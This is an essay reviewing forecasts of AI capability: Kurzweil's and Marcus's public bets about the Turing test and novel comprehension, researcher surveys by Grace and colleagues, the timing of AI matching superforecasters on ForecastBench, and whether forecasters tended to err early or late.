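### Kurzweil's deadline

In a talk quoted on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil says he predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In February 2014, as a director of engineering at Google, he gave the same date for computers that understand what people say and learn from experience. According to TheBlaze (2014), his project there was to base search on "really understanding what the language means".

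It is hard to say when a computer has met that description, but Kurzweil had also bet on something more definite. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), he wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wins if none does. In the usual form of this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The stakes are $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses.

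In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test contest that it was human. The psychologist Gary Marcus explained in an interview on the radio station WKNO (2014) that Alan Turing had guessed programs would get about this far by 2000. But the chatbot succeeded largely by dodging questions. When someone asked how many legs a millipede has, it answered, "Just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five."

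Kurzweil could have claimed to have won his bet, but he thought the chatbot wasn't good enough. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a convincing one. The bet is still open, and Metaculus forecasters give him an 85% chance of winning on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). A win would be weak evidence about reading, though, unless the judges asked about a long text.

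### Marcus and the new novel

Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded to the chatbot Eugene Goostman by proposing a comprehension challenge. He recalled in Scientific American that a program would have to watch any television show or YouTube video and answer questions about it. In the radio interview, he gave an episode of *Breaking Bad* as an example. Evading questions with jokes wouldn't help a program much in this test. Marcus set no deadline or pass mark.

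In 2022, Marcus proposed a bet to Elon Musk involving five tasks, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and answering questions about novels (Wadhwa, 2022). He predicted that in 2029 AI would "not be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions" about such things as plot, character and motivation.

Someone turned the prediction into a question on a play-money prediction market, *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, and had to decide whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year. One commenter pointed out that a chatbot could have absorbed every study guide and term paper on the internet. Traders nevertheless gave AI a 96% chance of succeeding.

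Marcus then made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he is at least 91% sure of winning.

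The reading task now specifies new mainstream novels and bars the AI from reading reviews of them, so it can't rely on study guides. The AI must go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", but the terms don't specify how many questions it may get wrong. In mid-2025, the best model in SagaScale answered about 80% of questions about novels correctly, and judges might disagree about whether that is reliable. Marcus and Brundage did set a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20 for one task, turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

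A task also counts if AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This rule is fair to Brundage, since companies may have no reason to build a system that writes obituaries. But it also means the judges must decide whether AI could have done a task that nobody tried.

Most of the bet is not about reading. Failing three of its tasks (writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries) would be enough for Brundage to lose, so Marcus could win and still have been wrong about novels. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, Marcus had an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on a related question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it before 2030.

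The bet has just over a year left. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct, adding that AI could "perhaps" do the reading task.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys show the expectations of a whole field, not just of the few people confident enough to bet. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, asking when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. None of the tasks was reading a book and answering questions about it. The closest were finding answers on the web, translating and writing.

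Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about the same tasks in 2022 and in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The table gives the date by which the 2016 respondents, taken together, thought AI had a 50% chance of managing each task. The last column shows how much the expected wait shortened between 2022 and 2023, using an average that leaves out the most extreme answers.

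| Task | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Fall in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the web, better than an expert | 2023 | 1.6 years |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2.7 years |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 1.2 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web, better than an expert | 2026 | 2.3 years |
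| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 5.0 years |
| Translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual text | 2033 | 2.5 years |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 6.1 years |

The expected wait fell for every task in the table, but the change was statistically significant for only three: bestsellers, open-ended questions and questions with no settled answer.

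The date for a bestseller has been especially unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run in 2019, that gave 2034. It also reanalyzes the 2016 answers with a different way of combining individual forecasts, which moves the 2016 date from 2049 to 2059. The answers themselves were the same, so a ten-year difference between two surveys may reflect the statistics more than researchers' opinions.

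Comparisons across all the tasks are confusing too. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 dates had moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. In the journal version of the 2024 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 15 of 18 were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. ChatGPT is unlikely to have made researchers more pessimistic about language tasks. The dates may be later partly because the surveys still included tasks that AI could arguably do already. A respondent who thinks AI can already do a task can answer only "zero years", so the combined date stays in the future as long as some others disagree.

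Russell's claim about decisions is closer to a broader question in these surveys, about when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast year for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, some researchers were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of reaching this level, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked how likely machines were to reach it by certain years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so most of that gap probably comes from the wording.

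The people who answered may not have been typical either. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 responded, and industry researchers, who may know more about unreleased systems, were less likely to respond than academics.

### Matching the best forecasters

People have also predicted when AI will match the best human forecasters. In a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

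Early in 2026, the institute estimated a date by extending the trend on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117. A preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later and was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. At that rate, AI would catch up in a little over a year:

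0.017 ÷ 0.015 per year ≈ 1.1 years

Counting from October 2025, that gives November 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027.

The calculation assumes that the next year will bring as much improvement as the last. But xAI had let Grok search the web and had averaged eight of its forecasts. If some of the gain came from steps like these, developers can't count on repeating it every year. The institute also gave separate dates of June 2026 for dataset questions and August 2026 for market questions. Both are earlier than the overall date, although a system that had caught up on both types should have caught up overall. Perhaps different systems led on each type, or the trends were too noisy to give consistent dates.

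In July 2026, the institute reported that the best systems had probably reached parity, four months before its central estimate but well inside the interval. This was also slightly earlier than Cowen had expected. Silver looks badly wrong, unless matching the best forecasters means matching a team of them who can talk to one another and update their forecasts. As far as the institute's account shows, Silver and Cowen didn't agree in advance on whether it did, so each could still claim to be right.

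The institute had also asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In the February 2026 results, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A later survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found the same order on a question about long software tasks. The July result doesn't show that any of the three ForecastBench dates was wrong, because the AI score was indistinguishable from the superforecasters' and not clearly better.

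Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters also doubted that passing the benchmark would mean much. Like Good Judgment, they objected to the old human forecasts and to questions that mostly reward access to data. One forecaster added that with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually pass "by chance". That worry is reasonable for a single winning score, but less so when several systems reach the same level.

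The panel members raised these doubts before the machines caught up, so their doubts are more credible than the same objections from someone who had just lost a bet.

### Which way the errors ran

A 50% date is the year by which researchers think machines have an even chance of achieving a task, not a prediction that they will achieve it in that year. If the dates are well judged, machines should achieve about half of the tasks before their dates and half after.

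Zhang and colleagues checked the early results of the 2016 forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and it did so in 2020. They expected AI to beat top poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in 2019. But the tasks completed first tend to be those completed earlier than forecast, so these two cases can't show that researchers were too pessimistic. Respondents expected about four of all the tasks to be done by January 2022, and only two were. They expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players around 2020, but that date passed without it doing so. The difference between four and two was small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that researchers had been too pessimistic.

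Since then, forecasters have mostly erred by predicting dates that were too late. All five tasks in the table with dates up to 2026 now look feasible, and ChatGPT could write a decent school history essay by 2023, three years before the predicted date. But nobody seems to have formally scored these tasks.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, one of the prize problems, came after three years, as Linford reported.

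Experts have been too cautious about programming as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. The set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, but a four-year error on a five-year forecast is large.

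One-year forecasts have done better. In a public survey about AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Some individuals have instead overestimated progress. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, by the end of 2025. The company did not achieve this. Turing was also too optimistic about chatbots, by at least 14 years. People who make bold public predictions are often unusually confident, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what most researchers expected. Since about 2022, researchers as a group have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it on tasks with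 a clear test. Broader claims, such as Kurzweil's about understanding, remain hard to score.
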